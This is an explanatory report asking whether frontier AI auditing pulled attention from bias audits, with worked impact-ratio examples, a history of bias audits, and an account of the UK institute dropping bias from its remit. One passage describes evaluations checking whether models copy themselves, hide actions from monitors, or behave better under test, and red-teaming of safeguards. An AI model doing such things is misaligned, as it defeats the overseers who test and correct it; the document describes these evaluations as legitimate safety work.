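# Did frontier model auditing displace attention to present-day harms?

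## Bias audits, frontier model audits and the claim of displacement

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard or claim, ideally by someone independent. Until 2023, most people used the term to mean a bias audit, which measures whether a system treats or serves groups of people unequally. A bias auditor might check whether a face-analysis product fails more often on women with dark skin, or whether a loan-scoring tool rejects one ethnic group more than another. From 2023, frontier audits grew alongside bias audits. A frontier audit is a third-party examination of the models, safeguards and practices of a company that builds frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time. Frontier auditors look chiefly for safety and security risks, such as models helping people build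 weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or humans losing control of the models.

Critics say frontier model auditing grew at the expense of bias auditing, drawing attention, money and official mandates toward possible catastrophes and away from the people whom AI systems already harm. Defenders answer that the two kinds of work help each other, or that bias auditing weakened for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Both sides have mostly asserted their positions without evidence. Whether one kind of auditing displaced the other is a question of fact, and working out which facts would settle it requires knowing what each kind of auditor does.

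### One model, two audits

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applicants. The model scores each CV against the job description, and the company interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. One thousand men and one thousand women apply, and 300 of the men and 210 of the women score above the cut-off.

A bias auditor starts with each group's selection rate, the share of the group that gets through, which is 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio, which for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign that a hiring procedure works against the group. To reach 0.80, the model would have had to pass 240 women, 30 more than it did.

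The rule is crude. It ignores sample size. With a thousand men and a thousand women, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 tries if sex made no difference to the model's results. If 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women pass, the ratio is still 0.70, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in seven. The ratio also doesn't show why the women fared worse. The model may mark down career breaks, or the men who applied may have had more of the experience the job needs. To find out, the auditor needs another test, such as giving the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other.

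The result of a bias audit also depends on which groups it compares. Suppose 500 people apply from each of four groups, and the model passes 40% of white women and Black men but only 20% of white men and Black women. Men and women then pass at the same rate, 30%, and so do Black and white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0, even though a Black woman is half as likely to pass as a white woman.

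The main test in a frontier audit of the same model is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass harm. For biological weapons, testers ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures of the kind a weapon-maker would need, and compare its answers with those of experts. Sometimes they give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and measure how much further the first group gets. For cyberattacks, they put the model in an isolated computer network with planted weaknesses and count the break-ins it completes. For loss of control, they check whether the model tries to copy itself, hide its actions from a monitor or behave better when it appears to be under test.

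Testers generally try to get the model's best performance, because a poorly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. They may also attack the safeguards by trying to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. The developer then compares the result, such as "12 of 40 hacking tasks completed", with a threshold it set beforehand.

The hacking result of "12 of 40" doesn't measure how the model treated the women whose CVs it rejected. If the company lowers its cut-off or tells the model to disregard career breaks, the impact ratio changes but the hacking result does not. If the developer trains the model to refuse requests for attack code, the hacking result may fall sharply even if the ranking of CVs stays the same. A system's hacking ability also doesn't determine whether it discriminates. A keyword filter from 2005 that couldn't hack anything could still discriminate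 against women, while a model that could bring down a power grid might rank applicants evenly.

A dangerous-capability tester can examine a model before any customer uses it, whereas a bias auditor examines the model together with its instructions, its cut-off and a particular pool of applicants, most of which come from the employer. In principle, a developer can usefully test its model on invented CVs before release, but it can't know what the ratio will be at a particular employer. An official who has paid for one kind of audit therefore has no grounds for saying that the other is covered. If funding for bias audits ended, frontier auditors would not already be doing that work.

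### How bias auditing arose

Bias audits are older than AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022), a summary of a paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, traces them to American activists of the 1940s and 1950s, who documented discrimination before it was illegal. The affected communities organised these studies themselves, with support from researchers. Later social scientists found it cheaper to send letters from invented people. In the best-known case, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, under names that employers would take for white or Black. About 9.7% of the CVs with white-sounding names drew a call back, against about 6.5% of the others. These human decisions had an impact ratio of roughly 0.67, slightly worse than that of the imaginary screening model above.

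Two investigations in particular brought the method to algorithms. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores that a commercial program called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Courts used these scores to judge how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The reporters checked who faced new charges within two years. Among the people who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Mathematicians soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both of these senses at once. A bias auditor therefore has to make a partly moral choice about which inequality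 to measure.

*Gender Shades*, the other investigation, came out in 2018. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from the face, using photographs of parliamentarians. According to Balakrishnan, the error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and up to 34% for dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the products a year later in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had sharply reduced their errors on dark-skinned women, but Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, neither of which was in the original audit, still had high error rates. This is about the best evidence available that public bias audits change products, though it covers only five companies and one task. That summer, Buolamwini presented the error gaps by skin type and gender to the science committee of the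 House of Representatives (Buolamwini, 2019).

Bias audits had known limits well before anyone blamed their problems on frontier models. Balakrishnan stresses that finding a screening model fair does not show whether the manager who reads its shortlist ignores the women on it. The same summary describes how the communities that once ran these studies dropped out as the work became more rigorous and easier to scale. If affected communities have little say in bias auditing today, part of the reason predates 2023.

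### What changed in 2023

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the text. The letter that set off the dispute already included a demand for frontier auditing. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

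In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May, the signers asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about the technology he helped to invent.

The British government quickly set up an institute to test frontier models, launching it around its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and an American institute followed in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both discrimination in housing and employment and technical checks on frontier models. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, read this as politicians bringing two rival camps together under one slogan.

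### The claim in its makers' own words

Complaints about distraction predate the pause letter. In 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future of AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. But in 2023 critics gained a target for this complaint, and the people who had built bias auditing pressed it hardest.

The fullest early statement came within days of the letter, which had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of the researchers behind that paper, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in DAIR (2023). The reply appeared on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after Google dismissed her in a dispute over the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations,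 such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out and steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers together with the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that require companies to document their training data and models and that hold builders responsible for their products' output. They also wanted a say for people affected by these systems, such as migrants at automated borders and workers who filter traumatic content.

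The reply does not mention audits. Its list of three harms does not include discrimination in hiring or lending, though the researchers do write that synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression. "Present-day harms" is a much wider category than what bias auditors measure, so even if a critic is right that these harms lost attention, it does not follow that bias audits did. Mitchell made the moral point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

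Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, used that point to argue about whose risks count. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker called his remark stunning in a May 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said the harms happening now fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and that calling them non-existential means only that they are not existential for a rich man. She thought talk of thinking machines distracts from the few corporations that decide what gets built and for whom. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes another interview, in which she objects to waiting until the most privileged are in danger before treating a risk as big enough to matter. She also told the news site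 Context that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm.

Raji, who had worked on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, said in June 2023 that the science-fiction story distracts from tractable problems that people could start working on immediately. Buolamwini came closest to claiming displacement in the strict sense. In October 2023, as her book *Unmasking AI* came out, she wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. The harms that concern her are concrete, and The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), which presents the book, mentions automated decisions about mortgages, job interviews and pay. In Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), she also accused some technology companies of hypocrisy in how they deal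 with bias.

Some critics suggested that companies had a motive for emphasising distant risks. Altman signed the extinction statement at about the time he suggested that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, published in Tech Policy Press, suggests that a distant and unfalsifiable danger suits a company better than rules on privacy, copyright and police use that would bind it now. This may be partly right, but companies could also have a motive for playing down distant risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges, and Meta developed large models that frontier rules might have burdened. Since companies had reasons to take either position, their motives are poor evidence of whether displacement took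 place.

Several of the critics also had a low opinion of audits themselves. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast DC Doesn’t*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, makes the distraction complaint and then criticizes audits too, because they leave under-resourced third parties to police companies worth billions. She calls that "a fairly weak foundation". Chen feared that under the banner of "AI safety" activists would end up administering routine technical audits, with no way left to challenge data extraction or workers' loss of power. Someone with this view would care little whether the number of bias audits rose or fell.

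### The premises

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this family of complaints the "Distraction Argument". Applied to auditing, it has four steps:

1. Attention and money are finite.
2. Frontier auditing took a growing share of them.
3. Auditing of present-day harms therefore lost.
4. The loss falls on people who are already disadvantaged.

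Attention and money are finite, and Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in a July 2023 essay that public attention tends to bunch on one thing at a time because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But the total devoted to AI's harms is not necessarily fixed. A philanthropist who funds frontier testing because she fears extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness, not bias audits. Alarm about AI could also make people more curious about its other effects, including discrimination. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that the two camps disagree about how far resources are zero-sum. They trace this to a deeper disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see any money spent on it as taken from real problems.

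Frontier auditing almost certainly took a growing share of attention, because it barely existed before 2023 and a share that starts near zero can hardly do anything but rise. The large sums that critics sometimes cite do not prove more than this. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That money is more for research than for audits, and without a matching figure for work on present-day harms, nobody can tell from it whether that work shrank.

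The argument depends on the word "therefore" in its third step. Bias auditing might have lost nothing, or it might have lost a great deal for other reasons: a government turned against anti-discrimination policy, employers saw no profit in paying for audits that might find bias, or a law requiring audits was too weak to make employers comply.

If bias auditing did lose out, the loss probably hurt groups with a history of unfair treatment, because bias audits exist to find harm to them. A Scientific American essay answering the extinction statement listed many harms that go unexamined when these audits stop, from wrongful arrests to routine discrimination in housing and health care. Roytburg and Miller call the worry "deferred justice", with equality put off until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. A defender of frontier auditing can fairly point out that an engineered pandemic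 would not spare the disadvantaged either. That is a reason to do frontier audits, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a biased model has already turned down.

### Four resources, two kinds of decline

People who say "distraction" often run together four things that can move separately.

Attention means what newspapers print, the public worries about and legislators spend time on. It can shift within a week and return within a month. Money means grants, public budgets and the fees that companies pay auditors, and it moves more slowly because many grants run for years. A mandate is the list of risks that a public body or an auditor is told to examine. Displacement can be stark in mandates because an official can quickly remove the word "bias" from the list. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a later version of the complaint, is largely about mandates. It finds political energy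 gathering around speculative future systems in Britain, the United States and even parts of the EU's AI Act.

Some expertise does not transfer between bias audits and frontier model audits, such as a discrimination lawyer's understanding of selection rates or a virologist's ability to grade answers about pathogens. Machine-learning engineers and the managers who run testing programmes could work on either kind of audit. If frontier auditing took people from bias auditing, it took them from these two groups.

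Each of the four can decline in a relative or an absolute sense. Imagine a country where auditors carry out 100 AI audits in a year, 90 of them for bias and 10 on frontier models. Three years later they carry out 300, of which 120 are for bias. This is a relative decline, because the share of bias audits has dropped from 90% to 40% even though auditors examine a third more systems for bias than before. If the number of bias audits had instead fallen from 90 to 60, the decline would be absolute, and auditors would no longer check some systems they used to check. Critics tend to cite shares and defenders tend to cite totals, so both can be right about the same country. Displacement in the strict sense means that the growth of frontier auditing caused a fall in auditing of present-day harms, so only an absolute decline can qualify.

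A third possibility is that bias audits increased, but by less than they would have if frontier models had never become a public concern. For example, they might have risen from 90 to 120 when they would otherwise have reached 200. That would be a real loss, and a rising total does not rule it out. It is harder to establish, though, because audits that never happened leave no record. Anyone claiming it needs a good comparison, such as a similar country or field without the frontier work.

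### Two replies

The more common reply is that the two agendas complement each other. Roytburg and Miller hold that a safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable, and Bristow and colleagues find that both camps favour many of the same policies, including robust regulation and impact assessments. The other reply is that the division of labour is deliberate, with a new body taking the new risks because equality regulators, courts and data-protection authorities already handle the old ones. The British government gave roughly this reason for the narrow agenda of its 2023 summit. Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory. They say this stops being possible once people multiply a small chance of extinction by countless future lives, since no present harm can outweigh the product. The division of labour works only if the existing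 bodies can do their share, and an equality regulator with no budget and no technical staff cannot.

### What would show displacement

To find displacement in a given place, one has to answer yes to three questions:

- Did auditing of present-day harms fall?
- Did it fall after frontier auditing grew?
- Did the growth of frontier auditing cause the fall, or did politics, commercial incentives or weak law?

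Timing can rule out some claims of displacement. If a bias audit regime was already failing before anyone tested a frontier model, frontier models did not cause that failure. A failure that began later is only weak evidence of displacement, however, because much else happened after 2023, including changes of government in Britain and the United States.

Causation is hard to establish, but a few comparisons help. If a government cuts bias work and frontier work together, hostility to regulation explains the cuts better than competition between the two does. If employers avoid audits under a law that never mentions frontier models, and the responsible agency seldom enforces it, the law's weakness is probably enough to explain this. If bias audits continue in places with a lot of frontier testing and collapse in places with none, displacement looks doubtful. It would be strong evidence of displacement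 if someone in authority had visibly moved a budget line, a team or a clause in a mandate from present-day harms to catastrophic risk, preferably with a date and a stated reason.

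## The UK institute and the removal of bias from its remit

In February 2025 the British government removed bias from the remit of its AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias. On its face, this is close to the strongest possible evidence of displacement, but how strong it is depends on how much bias work the institute had been doing and whether the programmes Kyle named could do that work instead.

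### The Taskforce, the summit and the open letter

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. The Taskforce received an initial £100 million, which Sunak said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. It also had jobs outside safety research, such as finding uses for AI in public services, but those went to civil servants elsewhere when the Taskforce became a permanent institute that November.

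Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He conceded that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet. But he argued that the summit should concentrate on them because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about, Computer Weekly reported. He also wanted the governments present to agree on a first international statement about them. The severity of these risks is a reasonable argument for putting them on the agenda, but it doesn't explain why discrimination should be left off. The government justified leaving it off by citing its division of labour with existing regulators.

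Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". The organisers of the letter were the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarises their complaint. They wrote that the summit was a closed event about remote risks, and that the companies that built the risky systems were helping to shape the rules, while algorithms were already getting people fired, lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. The signatories also thought that fixing these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. If they were right, the government was tackling the problems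 in the wrong order even for its own goal of managing future risks.

Damini Satija of Amnesty International came closer to alleging displacement. In Amnesty's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), she warned against letting speculation about existential threats lead the summit "at the expense of" people whose rights AI systems already violate. She pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit cheats the week before. A bias auditor would want to examine such tools.

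The critics were right about who was invited to the two-day conference and what the delegates discussed, but an event that short can do little to change how many bias audits a country carries out. The remit of a permanent institute matters more, and when the government published it, the critics appeared to have won a concession.

### What the institute was meant to examine

In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four priorities for the institute's first evaluations:

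1. Help that AI systems could give to people planning cyberattacks, weapons or disinformation.
2. Effects on society, including "biased outputs and reasoning", systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological harms.
3. The strength of the safeguards on AI systems.
4. Abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

The department was fairly specific about bias. It expected existing harms to grow as AI spread, so evaluators would study systems before and after release, partly from usage data and incident reports. The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias. Its stated scope even included narrow AI systems, which perform one specific task, if they had a high potential for harm. This would have allowed staff to test a CV-screening tool.

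In the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers made an equally broad promise to research "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The department wrote only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and it left the institute free to adjust its activities. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no say over whether a company released a model. The government promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

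### Kyle's letter

By February 2025 Labour was in power, and Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on the 14th. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let the public download them.

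The controversy arose from Kyle's written statement that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and vouching for them. He did not give a budget for either.

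Kyle still took the more speculative risks seriously. He told Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals, and that the country must not ignore the possibility. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, had read the original announcement differently, as a retreat from studying AI that escapes human control. The second of the four priorities from 2023 was the one that suffered.

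The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected at once. In 2023 the government had named it among the organisations whose work on social harms the new government institute would build on. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that national security and criminal misuse deserved attention. But he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had removed bias from the government institute's scope, and said it was unclear whether they still had a plan for the risks they had promised it would tackle. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he also cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. This was a shrewd argument because the government wanted people to adopt AI as fast as possible.

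His examples are weaker evidence than they seem, however. In the Dutch scandal, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, many of them from immigrant backgrounds, after a risk-scoring system had picked out some claims for checks. Testing a chatbot from OpenAI would not have revealed that fault. The scandals show that governments need bias audits of their own systems, but they do not show that a frontier institute should carry them out. The best argument that it should is that the 2023 remit covered narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

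Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was mostly worried about training data. He said that if the government stopped asking what goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would make those decisions for it. His worry is fair, but it is more about openness than discrimination, and an ordinary bias audit would not resolve it.

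### Had security been the focus from the start?

The government replied that nothing had really changed. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the fullest account of the exchange, quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth: "The institute’s focus from the start has been on security". Kyle (2025) likewise said in a statement to the Commons that the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. A spokesperson for his department went further, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

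The spokesperson's version is false as a description of the remit, because the department's 2023 paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". Hogarth's version is easier to defend because he was describing what the team did, and a team can spend most of its time on one part of a broad remit.

The AI Safety Institute had done some work on bias. When it described its approach to testing in February 2024, it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In a small early experiment, its researchers asked a language model for careers advice on behalf of teenagers with the same interests, and found that the advice changed with the parents' wealth. The experiment applied to social class the paired test that bias auditors use on CVs. Meyer adds that the institute had looked at how AI might reinforce social biases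 in transport and emergency services, and had invited researchers to apply for grants on such topics.

The institute's work on bias was not a large programme. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of testing, at least half of it before the renaming, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. The best models had gone from completing under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The department's headline findings also covered software engineering and how quickly cyber abilities were growing, but not bias. If the institute had been running a serious series of bias tests before Kyle's letter, one would expect the findings to mention them.

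Hogarth was roughly right about the institute's work, but the critics' point about its remit was also correct. Kyle removed bias from the remit when the institute had only begun to work on it. That matters less than closing a busy testing team would have, but it is still a loss, because the institute was growing quickly and might have done more work on bias later.

### Where Kyle sent the work

Kyle told the critics that other people were dealing with bias. If he was right, his letter only clarified who was responsible for what, and the public lost nothing. But the two programmes he named are not much of a substitute.

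The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a grant competition that the government opened in October 2023, shortly before the institute existed. It offered up to £400,000 in total, with at most £130,000 for any one project. Four projects won in 2024, in healthcare, finance, higher education and recruitment. The competition Kyle pointed to had therefore picked its winners the year before, and it provided no new money to replace the work the institute would no longer do. Its total funding was 1/250 of the Taskforce's initial budget. The institute soon opened its own fund for security research, with grants of up to £200,000 each, half the fairness competition's total, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

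AI assurance is the more serious programme. An assurance firm might carry out a bias audit, test a system's security or check a company's paperwork. In September 2025 ministers said they hoped to corner what the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* calls a new "AI trust industry", and promised an £11 million innovation fund. The fund is substantial, but it covers assurance of every kind, and nobody has said how much of it will go to bias. The deeper difficulty is that assurance is a market, so a firm can audit an employer's screening tool only if the employer hires it, and an employer that suspects its tool discriminates has an obvious reason not to.

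Meanwhile, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute ahead of the Budget of October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The trade association techUK lists the highlights of the AI package in *Budget Bytes* (2026): more than £415 million for security, including a biosecurity laboratory and new cyber defences, as well as sums for chip design, local growth and a health prize. The only highlight that clearly concerns a social harm is £23 million for an institute that studies the economic effects of AI. Ministers present this as an answer to workers' fears of losing their jobs in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). None of the listed items is for bias or fairness.

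The Equality and Human Rights Commission has the duty to enforce equality law. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that its annual budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut. She called lack of resources the greatest obstacle to regulating AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The commission's budget has to cover all of equality law, from unequal pay to disabled people's access to shops. The extra £120 million for the institute would fund the commission at its current budget for seven years.

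This gap is not a case of displacement by frontier testing. Ministers froze the commission's budget eleven years before anyone proposed a Frontier AI Taskforce, and successive governments kept it frozen. But the freeze does show how weak the division of labour was.

The commission, however, has more legal power than the institute. It can enforce the Equality Act against an employer whose software discriminates, while the institute can't compel anyone to do anything. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government did not deny the report but said that the institute was the best-funded of its kind in the world and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release.

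The institute has access to many of the most capable models before their public release because the companies allow it. The equality commission has no such arrangement and no right to approve a product in advance, so it generally hears of a biased model after somebody has used it on people. A team that already has the model running could test its careers advice or its treatment of invented CVs with little extra work. The strongest objection to Kyle's letter is that he told the government body best placed to look for bias in a frontier model before release not to concentrate on it. The winners of a grant competition can't take over the institute's access, which depends on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic.

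The department that Kyle said was handling bias no longer exists, and Kyle has left the post he held when he gave that assurance. Andy Burnham broke up the department in July 2026, the month he became prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity would move from there to the housing ministry. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the business department. The reshuffle isn't proof of neglect, and fairness work may continue under the new arrangement.

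### The social harms that stayed

The AI Security Institute's research has always extended beyond weapons and loss of human control over AI. The institute still features persuasion research as part of its main work, including a study in *Science* of how conversational AI changes political opinions. Its researchers ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also has a section on emotional reliance. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

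Criminals already use AI to defraud people and to make sexual images of children. Say reports that the criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop people making these images. Both crimes are present-day harms, and Kyle gave them more prominence in the same letter in which he removed bias from the institute's remit.

Kyle kept or promoted several present-day harms and dropped one group of them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual story that imaginary future harms push out real present ones. He mostly kept harms that criminals cause their victims or chatbots cause their users, and dropped those that banks, employers or police forces cause people who never chose to deal with the system. Leaving bias out was a choice about priorities and had little to do with the institute's abilities, since staff who can run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people can clearly compare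 a model's answers about men and women.

### What the human rights committee asked for

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, raised the complaint again. After more than a year of examining whether British law protects people from AI, it concluded that the law does not. Existing rules apply mainly to whoever uses an AI system and hardly at all to the company that designed it. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that regulators can't test a system before release or block it, and that the institute has no statutory power. The committee judges the risks to be especially acute for minoritised communities, including Black and minority ethnic people.

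The committee asked for an AI Bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it. The regulator would be able to test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists discrimination first among the three areas of risk, ahead of privacy and the right to a remedy. The members were also worried about frontier systems and evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns, since the same summary shows that their proposed prohibitions range from the misuse of profiling to the development of very powerful AI.

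Not everyone who gave evidence wanted new laws. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable" under existing legislation. The equality commission and other regulators preferred better coordination to a single super-regulator, and Stephenson's first request was for money.

The government had until 14 November to reply, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 30 November Burnham told another committee that AI might be approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was relying on a letter from the institute's staff, who warned that AI capabilities could outrun the human ability to control them, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human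 control, calls for global action*. He wants a G20 agreement on this in 2027. The warning may be correct, but his response shows that the prime minister was paying more attention to loss of control than to human rights that month.

### Was it displacement?

The mandate for auditing present-day harms shrank in absolute terms, because bias was on the institute's list of priorities in 2023 but not in 2025. Actual testing probably fell only slightly, since the institute had done so little of it. Ministers wrote the original mandate for an institute that would not have existed without alarm about frontier models. That alarm therefore led to bias being included in government testing, but wasn't enough to keep it there fifteen months later. In practice, auditing British employers, banks and police forces for bias was never the institute's job, and Kyle's letter didn't stop any of those audits.

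The removal of bias from the institute's remit came after frontier auditing grew, but the fall in the equality commission's budget did not. The lost funding probably matters more to people whom a biased system has turned down.

The cause is harder to settle. Kyle's own explanation supports the critics, because he openly chose "the most serious risks" over bias. A minister hostile to all AI oversight would have cut both kinds of work, and he didn't. But scarce resources can't have forced the choice. The institute had money and was about to get more, and a few researchers working on bias would have cost it very little.

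Politics is a more likely reason for dropping bias altogether. Kyle made his announcement in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Meyer saw the new remit as part of an effort to align with President Trump, whose administration was campaigning against diversity programmes. The odd pairing of bias with freedom of speech in Kyle's letter fits that reading, since the Trump administration was most likely to accuse a foreign AI institute of meddling in those two subjects. No document shows that this was his motive, and he may simply have wanted a clearer remit for a security body. Frontier testing gave him respectable priorities to replace bias, but it doesn't explain why the institute's work could include fraud, persuasion and loneliness but not discrimination.

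## The US institute between civil rights groups and the Trump administration

American officials tried to settle the argument about distraction before their own institute had opened. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. But she said other threats "also feel existential" to the people who face them. She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens can't tell fact from fiction.

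Whittaker had made much the same point that spring. Harris turned it into a definition when she said that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", in the same speech that announced the US AI Safety Institute. A White House note reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023) lists "Defining AI Safety" as one of the speech's three goals. Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to AI work in the public interest, including the prevention of discrimination. Money for present-day harms therefore grew on the day she announced a body to test AI models, though the pledge covered far more than audits.

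Of her four examples, only the facial recognition case is clearly something a bias auditor measures, since a healthcare algorithm, for instance, can be equally inaccurate for everyone.

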